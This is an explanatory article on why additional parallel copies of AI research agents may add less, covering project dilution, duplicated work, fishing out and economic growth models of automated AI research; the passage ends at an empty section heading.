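# Declining quality of marginal research problems as AI researcher numbers grow

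## Why copying researchers moves the question to their projects

When a research field grows, each new researcher tends to add less than the one before. The newcomers may be weaker than the people already there, or the work left for them may be less promising. These causes are hard to separate in a human workforce, because a growing field takes on weaker candidates and less promising problems at the same time. Research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and revise them with little human direction, make it possible to separate the two. Many copies of an agent can run at once, and all copies of a given model are equally able. If the hundredth copy still adds less than the first, the explanation must lie in what it works on. The question is therefore about the marginal project, meaning the project that somebody takes up only because there is one more researcher.

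How much later copies of an AI researcher add matters for forecasts of how fast AI research would move once AI systems do most of it. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, expects automation to bring an explosion in the number of "researchers", and he notes that most models of self-improving AI rely on that growing population as their main source of acceleration. If later copies add little, those models overestimate how much research would speed up.

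### A firm of Avas

A short exchange under a forum post sets out the disagreement well. In July 2025, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, announced a paper he had written with Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation. The paper is about the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI progress will become very rapid once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Kirk-Giannini also shared the abstract on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a post titled *Rebooting the Singularity*, and asked for feedback.

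A commenter disputed one of the paper's default assumptions, that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute (computing power, adjusted for how efficiently the software uses it). The commenter argued that a second copy of an AI system differs from a second human hire, who brings new ideas, training and background, because the copy brings nothing that the original lacks. The commenter also said that doubling a chatbot's thinking time or training does not double the quality of its results, and cited OpenAI's finding that linear gains in accuracy require exponential increases in compute.

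Kirk-Giannini thought accuracy was the wrong comparison, because people would copy a researcher to work on many tasks in parallel, not to get a better answer on one. He imagined a machine that could duplicate Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher at a top laboratory, any number of times. He then compared the total research effort, weighted by quality, from n copies of Ava with that from n further hires. The copies would start with no ideas or training beyond Ava's, but he did not expect this to hold them back much, since engineers can retrain and think of new things. The hires would deplete a fixed pool of talent, so later ones would on average fall further below Ava. He granted that research effort need not rise in proportion to the number of copies, but he was confident that it approximately would for an AI system as flexible as a human researcher.

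The commenter conceded that duplicating Ava a couple of times would raise output roughly in proportion, but argued that returns would diminish with more copies, because a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory" with every one of her biases and blind spots built in. The commenter thought scientific progress comes more often from collaboration and fierce disagreement than from a lone genius. The commenter also asked whether five instances of ChatGPT generating ideas for one research project would produce final ideas that are five times as good.

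Neither Kirk-Giannini nor the commenter offered a measurement of the effect's size. Kirk-Giannini asks about *effort*, and n equally able copies do supply n times as much effort as one. The commenter is mostly talking about *output*, meaning what the effort achieves. Both can be right, because a thousand Avas may do a thousand times the work and get far less than a thousand times the results. The Ava argument also only compares copies with further hires. It gives a good reason to expect copies to do better once the hiring pool thins out, but returns to copies could fall steeply even if copies beat hires at every headcount. The reply about working on many tasks in parallel assumes that there are many tasks worth doing.

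Trammell, who heads economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, partly agrees with the commenter about blind spots. He writes that even if every instance of a present-day model were as clever as Einstein, the instances would share the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr. He considers this a severe limitation today but not a permanent one, because developers can alter neural networks far more freely than anyone can alter a brain.

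A firm need not copy only one person, either. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee, every copy with that employee's skills and 30 times a human's thinking speed. This would multiply the companies' cognitive labour by 900. It would also keep whatever variety the original staff had, so that the blind spots of one Ava would not be the blind spots of the whole firm. But nothing in the scenario supplies 900 times as many good things to work on. (The interviewees' main worry was different again: they expected a shortage of computing power for experiments.)

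### Why one more researcher may add less

*Researcher dilution* is the fall in average ability as a growing workforce takes in weaker recruits. It happens when a firm hires from a shrinking pool, and copying researchers eliminates it.

*Project dilution* is the fall in the value of the marginal project as a field adds researchers of equal ability. Suppose Ava has a list of ideas and starts on the best one. A copy of Ava, knowing this, starts on the second best, and the tenth Ava gets the tenth best. All ten work equally well on different projects, but the tenth contributes less because her idea is worse.

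*Duplication* occurs when two or more researchers do work that adds little beyond what one of them would have found. Trammell explains that research is so exposed to it because a factory can double its output by doubling its inputs and doing the same thing twice, while a laboratory that does the same research twice only gets a second description of the same algorithm, which is worth very little. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, a doctoral student at MIT and a pair of cryptographers in the University of California system each gave the same open problem to the same AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and submitted their papers three hours apart. The second paper may contain a different route or some useful reassurance, but it can't also be the first solution to the problem.

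Project dilution and duplication are easy to confuse because both are problems with the researchers' work, not with the researchers. But either can occur without the other. Ten copies could face ten equally good problems and all pick the same one, which is duplication without project dilution. If a careful manager instead gave each copy a different problem, there would be no duplication, but the later copies would get worse problems. In practice, the manager may well accept weaker projects to keep the copies from repeating each other's work.

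The groupthink objection to staffing a firm with copies of one researcher, Ava, has two parts. If every copy ranks the problems in the same order, the copies will crowd onto the same few. And if there are good problems that Ava would never think of, adding more copies won't put them on the firm's list, so the list will be shorter than one drawn up by a mixed group.

Researcher dilution, project dilution and duplication all arise among researchers working at the same time. *Fishing out* happens over time, as earlier researchers find the easier ideas and leave the harder ones. A laboratory with only one researcher for fifty years would have no dilution or duplication, but its results could still slow down. The two kinds of decline are hard to tell apart in historical data because research workforces have grown while problems have got harder. Trammell argues that experiments would have to separate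 them deliberately, for instance by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined research problem and comparing their progress over the same fixed period.

### The growth model

Economists keep the two apart with a model of innovation that goes back to Jones (1995). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its usual form it reads:

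$$\dot{A} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

$A$ is the level of technology. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues take it to be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when it takes less computing power to train a model of a given ability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, $A$ rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. $\dot{A}$ is the rate of progress at a given moment, or how much technology improves per unit of time, and $L$ is the amount of research labour at work at that moment.

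The *parallelization exponent*, $\lambda$ (lambda), is the percentage by which the current rate of progress rises when one percent more researchers work at once. If $\lambda$ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them raises the rate by about 41%, and multiplying them by ten a little more than triples it. If it is 0, adding researchers does not change the rate.

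The exponent $\beta$ (beta), called the *fishing-out exponent*, measures how fast proportional progress gets harder as the technology level $A$ rises. Dividing both sides of the equation by $A$ gives the percentage growth rate of technology, which equals $L^{\lambda}$ times $A^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0, a constant number of researchers produces the same percentage improvement every year, but if $\beta$ is above 0, that percentage shrinks as $A$ rises. With a hypothetical $\beta$ of 0.5, a 700-fold rise in $A$ would reduce the same researchers' percentage rate of improvement to about one twenty-sixth of what it was. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors that steady growth has required ever more research effort, as a positive $\beta$ implies.

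So $\beta$ captures fishing out, while $\lambda$ captures whatever goes wrong among researchers working at the same time. If an economist measures $L$ by headcount, weaker recruits lower the estimate of $\lambda$, but if the economist weights researchers by ability, their weakness shows up in $L$ and does not affect $\lambda$. A human value of $\lambda$ based on headcounts therefore includes some researcher dilution that copies of one AI model would not suffer, which would make it too low for them. But human researchers also differ from one another in ways that copies do not, and if copies duplicate more work as a result, the same value would be too high. It isn't obvious which correction is larger.

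When AI systems do the research, labour itself depends on technology. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines AI labour as computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, since a more efficient algorithm lets the same machines do more work. This formula treats every unit of labour as equally good, so it rules out researcher dilution, and $\lambda$ has to capture any other penalty for working in parallel. Progress then speeds itself up on a fixed stock of computers only if the returns to research, $r = \lambda/\beta$, exceed 1, as in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

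### Ten projects and ten researchers

An invented example shows how much of the loss copying removes. Ava has a list of ten projects. The best is worth 100 units, the next 80, the next 64, and so on, each worth 20% less than the one before. A researcher as able as Ava gets the full value of a project in a year, and one who is 10% less able gets 10% less. The best researcher takes the best project, the next best takes the next, and no two researchers do the same work. The totals for one year are as follows.

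| | Ten equally good projects | Each project worth 20% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal copies of Ava | 1,000 | 446 |
| Ava and nine recruits, each 10% less able than the one before | 651 | 344 |

The human firm, in the bottom right corner, produces 344, which is 656 short of the 1,000 that ten equal researchers would produce on ten equally good projects. Replacing the recruits with copies of Ava raises the total to 446, which is still 554 short. Copying therefore eliminates researcher dilution but leaves 84% of the loss. The tenth Ava adds only 13, even though she is as good a researcher as the original.

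That split depends on the rates, which are made up. If projects lost 5% of their value at each step and recruits lost 20% of their ability, ten recruits would produce about 390 and ten copies about 803. Copying would then recover roughly two thirds of the loss. In general, copying should help more when talent is scarcer relative to good problems.

The example also leaves out duplication, and it doesn't take much duplication to change the result. Suppose the ten Avas unintentionally pair off on the top five projects, and the second Ava on each adds nothing. Output drops to 336, less than the firm with the weakening recruits got from ten different projects. If all ten pick the top project, output is 100.

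Now suppose that a single Ava works through the original list at one project a year. She also ends up with 446, but it takes her ten years, and she experiences fishing out as her yearly total falls from 100 in the first year to 13 in the last. If the list never changes, the ten copies lose nothing by working at the same time and just reach the poor projects sooner. But real lists do change. Ava on her own can use the result of each project to choose the next. She may drop the fourth idea because the third has failed, or find a better one along the way. Ten copies who start at the same time have to choose without those results.

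The example fits the growth model only loosely, because no single $\lambda$ describes it. Going from one Ava to two raises output by 80%. If the list continues in the same way past the tenth project, going from ten to twenty raises output by about 11%, and the total can never pass 500, however many Avas there are. If the value of the projects levelled off further down the list, later copies would add much more. Cunningham and colleagues do not assume that $\lambda$ stays constant, and Trammell thinks it implausible that doubling the researchers would keep speeding up progress by the same proportion however many there already were.

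There are four main views on how serious the loss on the project side is. The first is that good problems run out, so extra copies soon end up on poor ones, as models of depletion imply. The second is that parallel copies repeat each other's work because researchers who think alike choose similar problems. In models of repeated work, this makes returns fall even where good problems remain. The third is that extra agents can stay useful with good portfolio allocation, which means deciding how many researchers and how much computing power each research direction receives. The fourth is that each discovery opens up new good problems, so the list grows while the copies work through it.

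## The view that good problems run out

The first reason to think that extra copies of AI researchers would soon be working on poor projects is that, historically, steady growth has taken ever more research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) examined a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort was rising and its productivity was falling sharply in all of them.

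### The price of steady growth

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the percentage growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it:

$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\dot{A}/A}{L}$$

If $\lambda$ is 1 in the growth model, this ratio equals $A^{-\beta}$, so its fall measures fishing out. A field that keeps the same percentage growth rate but needs three times as many researchers has lost two thirds of its research productivity.

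Their best-known example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. They estimate that sustaining this doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers when they wrote as in the early 1970s. For the whole economy, they compare research effort with growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute what the pattern means but also find it in US Census data. Since 1977, growth in sales per worker has stayed roughly flat while spending on research and development (R&D) has tripled.

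Research input grew eighteenfold for chips and threefold for the economy, but chips improved far more over the same period. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubles about twenty times in forty years, so each doubling took only about 15% more researchers than the one before. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles little more than once in forty years, and research input tripled over that one doubling. If $\lambda$ is 1, these figures put $\beta$ at roughly 0.2 for chips and 1.4 for the economy, and the returns to research, $r$, at roughly 5 and 0.7. These estimates are crude, but the gap between them is large. If AI systems did all the research, progress would speed itself up in a field where $r$ is above 1. A field with the returns of chip-making would easily clear that threshold, and a field with the returns of the whole economy would miss it. Whether AI research would clear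 it therefore depends on how fast ideas get harder to find.

Other work supports the basic pattern. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, presents the findings alongside complementary evidence from other papers. The blog Nintil cites a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund, who applied the same method outside the United States and got the same result.

### Doubts about the measure

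An early draft with the same title, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), put the increase for chips at 75-fold, about four times the published figure. The direction of the trend stayed the same, but such a large revision is a reason not to rely heavily on any exact value.

The benchmark is also disputed. *Should-Read*, Equitable Growth's short commentary on the paper, asks why it should be steady percentage growth. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that total factor productivity has grown by roughly constant amounts, not constant percentages, across many countries and periods. *Is Growth Additive?*, by Callum Jones (not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom), López-Salido and Philippon, finds strong evidence of the same pattern in US data. If these papers are right, ordinary progress produces a falling percentage growth rate.

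Research productivity in chips rises instead of falling if it is measured by the number of transistors added rather than by percentage growth. After twenty doublings, the next one adds about a million times as many transistors to a chip as the first did, so even with 18 times as many researchers, each adds more than 50,000 times as many. Measuring absolute gains improves the economy-wide figures less. If those gains stay constant from year to year while research input triples, each unit of research still produces a third of what it used to. Percentages are probably the right measure for forecasts of AI progress, because a 10% gain in algorithmic efficiency lets the same computers do about 10% more AI labour whatever the starting level.

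Fort and colleagues object to inferring anything about ideas from growth, because regulation and market structure also affect growth and the link between ideas and output may change over time. They counted ideas more directly, by matching patents to the records of all US firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose over the period. They fell among publicly traded firms, but citations and breakthrough patents per dollar rose even there.

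Fort and colleagues also estimated how a given firm's patenting changes with its R&D spending. In the late 1970s, 1% more spending was associated with 0.26% more patents, and by the 2010s with 0.48% more. This is good evidence that the marginal dollar has not become less effective at producing patents. But an elasticity of 0.48 also means that a firm that doubles its R&D gets only about 39% more patents. So even the strongest data against fishing out show steeply diminishing returns when one firm expands, which is closer to the situation of a laboratory adding copies. However, 0.48 can't be treated as a value of $\lambda$, because Fort and colleagues do not claim that their estimates are causal, and a firm may spend the extra money on work that it never patents. They also acknowledge that the ideas that matter most for growth may go unpatented and could be getting scarcer.

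Ekerdt and Wu (2024) raise the most relevant objection for copies of an AI model in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*. They argue that a substantial part of the historical decline is researcher dilution, a transitional effect of the research sector's expansion rather than a permanent feature of knowledge. To that extent, Bloom and colleagues' figures overstate the difficulty a growing population of copies would face.

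All of this evidence comes from comparing decades. To apply it to a hundred researchers who start work at the same time, we need an account of how good ideas are distributed among bad ones.

### Research as random draws

The economist Samuel Kortum proposed in 1997 that each research attempt is like a random draw from a distribution of ideas, and that people use only the best idea found so far. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, works out what follows for different distributions. After $K$ draws, the chance that the next one beats all of them is about $1/K$ whatever the distribution, for the same reason that today has about a 1 in $K$ chance of being the hottest of the last $K$ days if the weather has no trend. The distribution determines how large any improvement is.

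In an exponential distribution, very good ideas become rarer at a constant rate. If the average idea is worth 1, the chance that an idea is worth more than $x$ is $e^{-x}$. An idea that beats the current best then beats it by 1 on average, however high the current best already is. The $N$th draw has a $1/N$ chance of being the best so far, so it adds $1/N$ to the expected best, which comes to

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}$$

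Ten draws give 2.93 and twenty give 3.60, so the second ten add 0.67 between them.

A Pareto distribution, also called a power law, has a fatter tail. The chance that an idea is worth more than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-a}$, where a smaller $a$ means a fatter tail. When an idea beats the current best, it does so by a constant percentage on average, so the improvements grow as the record rises. The expected best eventually grows in proportion to $N^{1/a}$. If $a$ is 2, doubling the number of draws raises it by about 41%, no matter how many draws came before. At the other extreme, the distribution has a ceiling that no idea's value can exceed.

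The table below shows the expected value of the best idea in each case. The average idea is worth 1 in every column, the ceiling is 2, and the power law has $a = 2$.

| Number of draws | Ceiling at 2, all values equally likely | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 2.93 | 2.84 |
| 20 | 1.90 | 3.60 | 3.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 7.49 | 28.0 |
| 2,000 | 2.00 | 8.18 | 39.6 |

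Whether the tail is exponential or a power law hardly matters with ten draws, but matters more than anything else with a thousand. Another thousand draws raise the value of the best idea by 9% under the exponential tail, 41% under the power law, and practically nothing if there is a ceiling. A laboratory that tried ten agents would struggle to tell an exponential tail from a power law, and would learn little about the value of the thousandth agent.

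The tail matters in the same way for long-run growth. Kortum showed that if the number of draws grows exponentially, a power-law tail produces steady percentage growth, while an exponential tail produces constant absolute gains, so the percentage growth rate falls towards zero. The exponential case closely resembles the additive growth that Philippon reports, though many other things could also produce that pattern.

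In this model, depletion makes every researcher less productive, but it makes late copies much less productive than early ones only when the copies are numerous compared with all the research that came before. Suppose a field has already used up 10,000 draws and a hundred copies then take one each. The first copy has a 1 in 10,001 chance of finding a new best idea, and the hundredth has a 1 in 10,100 chance, which is only 1% lower. In the growth model, this case corresponds to a positive $\beta$ with a $\lambda$ close to 1. The gap between copies becomes large if automation adds so many researchers that they soon outnumber all the earlier draws.

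Jones argues that combining ideas can sustain growth even when the tails are thin. New ideas often combine existing ones, as Gutenberg's printing press combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. If a recipe can include or leave out each of $N$ ingredients, there are $2^N$ possible recipes, so every new ingredient doubles the number. Under an exponential tail, each doubling adds about 0.69 to the expected value of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, so does the value of the best recipe, even without a power law.

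Jones also tests the two versions by the number of valuable new ideas per year. In Kortum's version, this number should stay constant even as the number of researchers grows, because each idea is a large proportional improvement. In the combinatorial version, improvements are smaller and their number has to rise. Counts of patents, breakthrough patents and academic publications have risen substantially, which Jones takes as support for the combinatorial version.

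But somebody still has to evaluate the recipes, and most of them may be bad. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked Paul Romer whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Going from 20 ingredients to 21 creates about a million new recipes. If each copy of an AI researcher can test only one recipe at a time, doubling the copies only doubles the number of recipes tested, and the exponential column of the table applies to the firm again. The new combinations help the later copies only if researchers can dismiss most of them without trying them.

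Random draws are also least realistic here. Cunningham points out in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, which is still draft notes, that if search were undirected, a caveman would be as likely as a software engineer to invent the transformer (the design behind today's language models). In practice, people use what they have learned to decide what to try next. How much this helps depends on the field. If trying one option gives no information about the others, as in discovering new viruses, a clever searcher can do little except avoid repeats. But a clever searcher can skip most of the poor options when results follow a hidden pattern, so AI could help a great deal in those fields.

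Directed search should make all the copies more productive, but it also makes them less equal. When nobody can tell good ideas from bad in advance, no copy gets a worse assignment than any other. Ava can put the best projects at the top of her list only if she can rank them, and the better she ranks them, the worse the tenth project will be compared with the first.

### Apples within reach

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) assumes that some searchers can solve problems that others cannot, a difference that random draws leave out. Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, wanted to explain why agents had made real advances on Erdős's mathematical problems, in Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch experiment and in the nanoGPT speedrun, yet seemed to be picking only low-hanging fruit. One of their examples comes from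 AlgoTune, a benchmark on which agents try to make numerical programs run faster. In one of the largest gains on the benchmark, an agent made a program 142 times as fast by replacing plain Python code with calls to a standard fast library.

In the model, an algorithm is a tree and the possible improvements to it are apples. An agent is cheap to run but can reach only the lower part of the tree, while humans can reach all of it. "Low" simply means whatever an agent can do. Let $h$ be the agent's reach, or the share of all apples that it can get to. (Cunningham and Shetty call this $\lambda$, which would clash with the parallelization exponent.) Let $x_H$ and $x_A$ be the spending on humans and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. Then:

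$$\text{apples remaining} = h\,e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-h)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

The first term covers the low apples, which both humans and agents pick. The second covers the high apples, where agent spending makes no difference. Each unit of spending removes a fixed fraction of the apples still within the picker's reach, so each further unit yields fewer apples.

A firm that wants the most apples for its money should compare what one more unit of spending brings from each picker. For the agent this is $r_A$ times the low apples remaining, and for humans it is $r_H$ times all the apples remaining. As long as $h r_A$ is greater than $r_H$, the agent is the better buy at first. Human spending thins both parts of the tree in the same proportion, so it cancels out when the two yields are set equal, and what remains is a fixed limit on agent spending:

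$$\bar{x}_A = \frac{1}{r_A}\ln\!\left(\frac{h\,(r_A - r_H)}{(1-h)\,r_H}\right)$$

A firm should spend the first $\bar{x}_A$ of its budget on agents and anything beyond that on humans.

Suppose the agent can reach half the apples and picks at a rate of 10, while humans pick at a rate of 1. At the start, spending on the agent brings in apples five times as fast as spending on humans. The limit is $\ln(9)/10$, or about 0.22 units of money. By then the agent has cleared eight ninths of the low apples, which is 44% of the whole tree. Spending the same amount again would clear only about another 5% of the tree if it went to the agent, but 11% if it went to humans.

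Another way to value the agent's work is to estimate how much people would have had to spend to solve the same number of problems, starting when none had been solved.

| Agent spending | Apples cleared | Human spending needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 44% | 0.59 |
| 0.44 | 49% | 0.68 |
| 0.88 | 50% | 0.69 |

The first run is worth 0.59 units of human spending, and three more runs of the same size together add about 0.1. Even a thousand copies could not clear more than 50% of the tree, because they all have the same reach. Cunningham and Shetty conclude that two agents are not as good as two humans, even though one agent can be as good as one human. In this model, the copies run out of good problems they can solve while half of the good problems are still on the tree, and a person could solve those.

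An agent's apparent value also depends on who has already worked on the algorithm. If humans had already spent 1 unit on the tree, the agent's first run would clear 16% of the original crop instead of 44%. It would leave 20% of the apples instead of 56%, because humans had already picked some of the high ones. If other agents had already picked from the tree, a new run would achieve very little.

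Cunningham and Shetty give inconsistent estimates of what an agent run is worth in practice. In their introduction, they say that agents, as of March 2026, could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about one week of professional labour. Later, they put the March 2026 figure at around a month, which they call a very loose reading of the evidence. For the shorter estimate, they cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who judged that an AI had made between a few days' and a bit over a week's progress on one task. The fourfold difference matters a good deal for anyone deciding how much to spend on agents, but it does not affect the claim that a second run adds far less than the first, since that follows from the limit on reach.

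### Why progress comes in jumps

In the apple-picking model, each new generation of AI agents brings a one-time gain, which the firm keeps. Once the agents have solved the problems they can, their returns collapse and the firm goes back to paying humans, who make progress at the same proportional rate as before. Most models of automated AI research instead imply that better AI makes progress permanently faster.

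A better model starts the process again. Suppose that after the first agent stops, a new one can reach 60% of the apples instead of 50%, still at a rate of 10. It can pick the newly reachable tenth of the crop and the few apples that the first agent left. If nobody has picked anything in between, it picks another 11% of the original crop before humans become more cost-effective again. Cunningham and Shetty don't expect these steps to be visible in overall progress, partly because new models arrive so often and partly because AI also helps humans with their own work.

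The jumps should also be larger in some areas than in others. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that most of the remaining improvements to pre-training, the long first stage of building a language model, are hard to find, because testing whether a change works at full scale is slow and expensive. Agents should do better at improving prompts, where each test is quick and inexpensive. In their later paper on recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues explain how such differences could produce temporary "growth spurts". If a system depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them need almost no computing power, overall efficiency only doubles. Some processes also have little room to improve. A kernel (a small program that does the basic calculations on a chip) that already runs at 50% efficiency can improve at most by a factor of two, however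 many agents work on it.

Progress could still sustain itself if the apples that agents pick help to build better agents. Cunningham and Shetty sketch a version of the model in which each generation's reach depends on the total harvest so far. Progress then continues without further human help only if there are enough apples just above the agents' current reach that each increase in reach yields a harvest large enough to produce a bigger one. They call this version a proof of concept and do not estimate how dense the apples are. Cunningham and colleagues use a different model to roughly quantify a similar condition. They calculate that a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, their measure of AI capabilities, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. They estimate that the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is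 about 9%, although they think it has been increasing.

Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge three limitations of their static model. It treats progress as depending only on thinking, whereas AI research also needs scarce computing power for experiments. It also assumes that the chance of finding one apple does not depend on which others have been picked. Real researchers can direct their attention, and Cunningham and Shetty say it isn't clear whether this would change the results much. The model also fixes the number of apples, although they note that human discoveries create opportunities for new discoveries by agents. If picking a high apple sometimes brought others within reach, the agent in the example could get past 50% without itself improving.

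## The view that parallel copies repeat each other

Extra researchers can add little even when good problems are plentiful, because several of them may do the same work. Trammell uses a difference between goods and ideas to explain why a second identical paper adds almost nothing, even though a second identical factory doubles output. Factory goods are *rival*, meaning that one customer's use of an item keeps it from everybody else, so a second batch is worth having. Ideas are *nonrival*, so once somebody has written down an algorithm, everyone can use it and nobody needs to write it again. More researchers therefore speed up progress only if they can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

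### Stepping on toes

Growth economists call the loss from overlapping work the "stepping on toes" effect and represent it in the growth model with a parallelization exponent $\lambda$ below 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a hundred researchers make progress ten times as fast as one, so each achieves on average a tenth of what a lone researcher would. Ninety-nine researchers would progress 9.95 times as fast as one, so the hundredth adds only 0.05, half the average. The hundredth researcher may look as productive as the others, but colleagues would have made about half of those discoveries anyway. A firm that valued another copy at the average output of its existing copies would overestimate it by a factor of two.

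Some well-known forecasts assume no such loss. Naam writes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that in the illustrative model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of 1. He adds that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That would put $\lambda$ near 1.4, meaning extra researchers would help each other more than they got in each other's way.

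Competition between firms can make the overlap worse. Research on patent races has found that competing firms choose projects that are more alike than is best for society. *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments* (Bulut and Moschini, 2005) revisits this result for firms that can also rely on trade secrets. For example, one firm may be working on a project worth 100 while nobody works on another worth 40. A second firm that joins the race has an even chance of winning the 100, so it expects 50 and ignores the other project. Society then gets 100 instead of 140. A company that owned all the copies would bear this loss itself and would try to avoid it, but rival laboratories running similar models would not.

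*Academia x Industry* (2026) warns of the same waste among research teams that use AI agents. It advises researchers, before they invest in a project, to work out which tools and innovations will appear anyway.

### How many projects the copies cover

A simple calculation shows how much overlap can arise by chance. Suppose there are $M$ equally attractive projects, and each of $N$ researchers picks one at random without consulting the others. The chance that any one researcher misses a particular project is $1 - 1/M$, so the chance that all of them miss it is $(1 - 1/M)^N$. The expected number of projects with at least one researcher is therefore

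$$M\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{N}\right]$$

With 100 researchers and 100 projects, this comes to about 63 distinct projects. Roughly 37 good projects have nobody working on them, although a manager could have covered all 100 by giving each researcher a different one. The table shows the results for other numbers of researchers with the same 100 projects. If progress is proportional to the number of distinct projects, the last column gives $\lambda$ for each number of researchers.

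| Researchers | Distinct projects | Percentage rise in distinct projects from 1% more researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 87 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100 | nearly 0 |

With these illustrative figures, a laboratory that tried ten agents would find almost no duplication and might conclude that the next thousand would be nearly as useful.

But duplication does not always cause diminishing returns. If the number of good projects also grew to 1,000, a thousand researchers would cover about 632 of them. More than a third of the labour would still go to waste, but ten times as many researchers would complete ten times as many distinct projects, so $\lambda$ would be 1. Random overlap lowers $\lambda$ only if the number of researchers grows faster than the number of good projects.

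The calculation also gives an optimistic figure, because it assumes that the copies have no favourite approach. If 9 agents choose evenly among 11 approaches to a problem, they cover about 6.3 approaches on average. If each agent instead picks the same favourite with probability 0.6 and each of the other ten approaches with probability 0.04, the favourite is almost certain to be tried, but each of the others has only a 31% chance. The expected total then falls to about 4.1. Doubling the team to 18 agents raises it to 6.2, roughly the same as for 9 agents without a favourite.

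Strong preferences alone do not cause this. Nine people with equally strong preferences, but each with a different favourite, would cover about 7.0 approaches. The nine agents cover fewer because they all lean towards the same approach, as copies of one model might. Only experiments can show how strongly real agents share a preference.

### When repetition is worth paying for

Two researchers can work on the same problem without wasting effort, because the first may fail. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time. The tenth attempt raises the chance by about 4 percentage points, whereas the tenth researcher would have had a 10% chance on a fresh problem of the same difficulty. The tenth attempt is therefore the better use of time only if the crowded problem is worth more than about two and a half times as much as the fresh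 one.

Parallel attempts also save time. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, studied research problems with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success, and showed that scheduling them in parallel can shorten the expected time to completion. If each attempt in the example with a 10% chance takes a year and costs one unit, ten at once cost ten units and finish within the year. Trying them one at a time and stopping at the first success costs 6.5 units on average, but may take ten years. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* finds that backing more approaches is more worthwhile when the benefits are larger and when any single approach is less likely to work.

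Replication also catches mistakes. If each checker misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time, three independent checkers all miss it only 0.8% of the time. Attempts that look like duplicates may differ in useful ways. *Academia x Industry* points out that several teams might set agents to optimise the same type of program but use different skills, strategies and prompts, so their solutions may be worth combining.

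All of these benefits depend on the attempts failing for different reasons. The next table compares three hypothetical sets of problems on which a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time on average. In the middle column, half the problems are too hard for every copy, and each attempt at the others has a 20% chance of success. In the last column, 90% are too hard for every copy, and any copy can solve the rest.

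| Number of attempts | Independent attempts | Half the problems beyond every copy | Nine tenths beyond every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 50 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

With one attempt per problem, the success rate is the same in all of these cases, but with repeated attempts the results differ enormously. The last column resembles the apple-picking model, in which a thousand copies can solve only the problems that one could.

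Checking suffers in the same way. If three copies share the blind spot that hides an error, all three miss it 20% of the time, and their agreement gives false reassurance. The loss is also large when a firm averages its copies' opinions, for instance on which proposal to fund. If the correlation between any two copies' errors is $\rho$, then $n$ opinions are worth as much as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

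independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, a hundred copies are worth about four independent judges, and no number of copies is worth more than four. Different models might make less closely related errors. The trade magazine article destinationCRM's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* describes research from NTT Research and Harvard in which teams that combined models with complementary strengths did better than teams built from one model.

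### Trammell's ceiling

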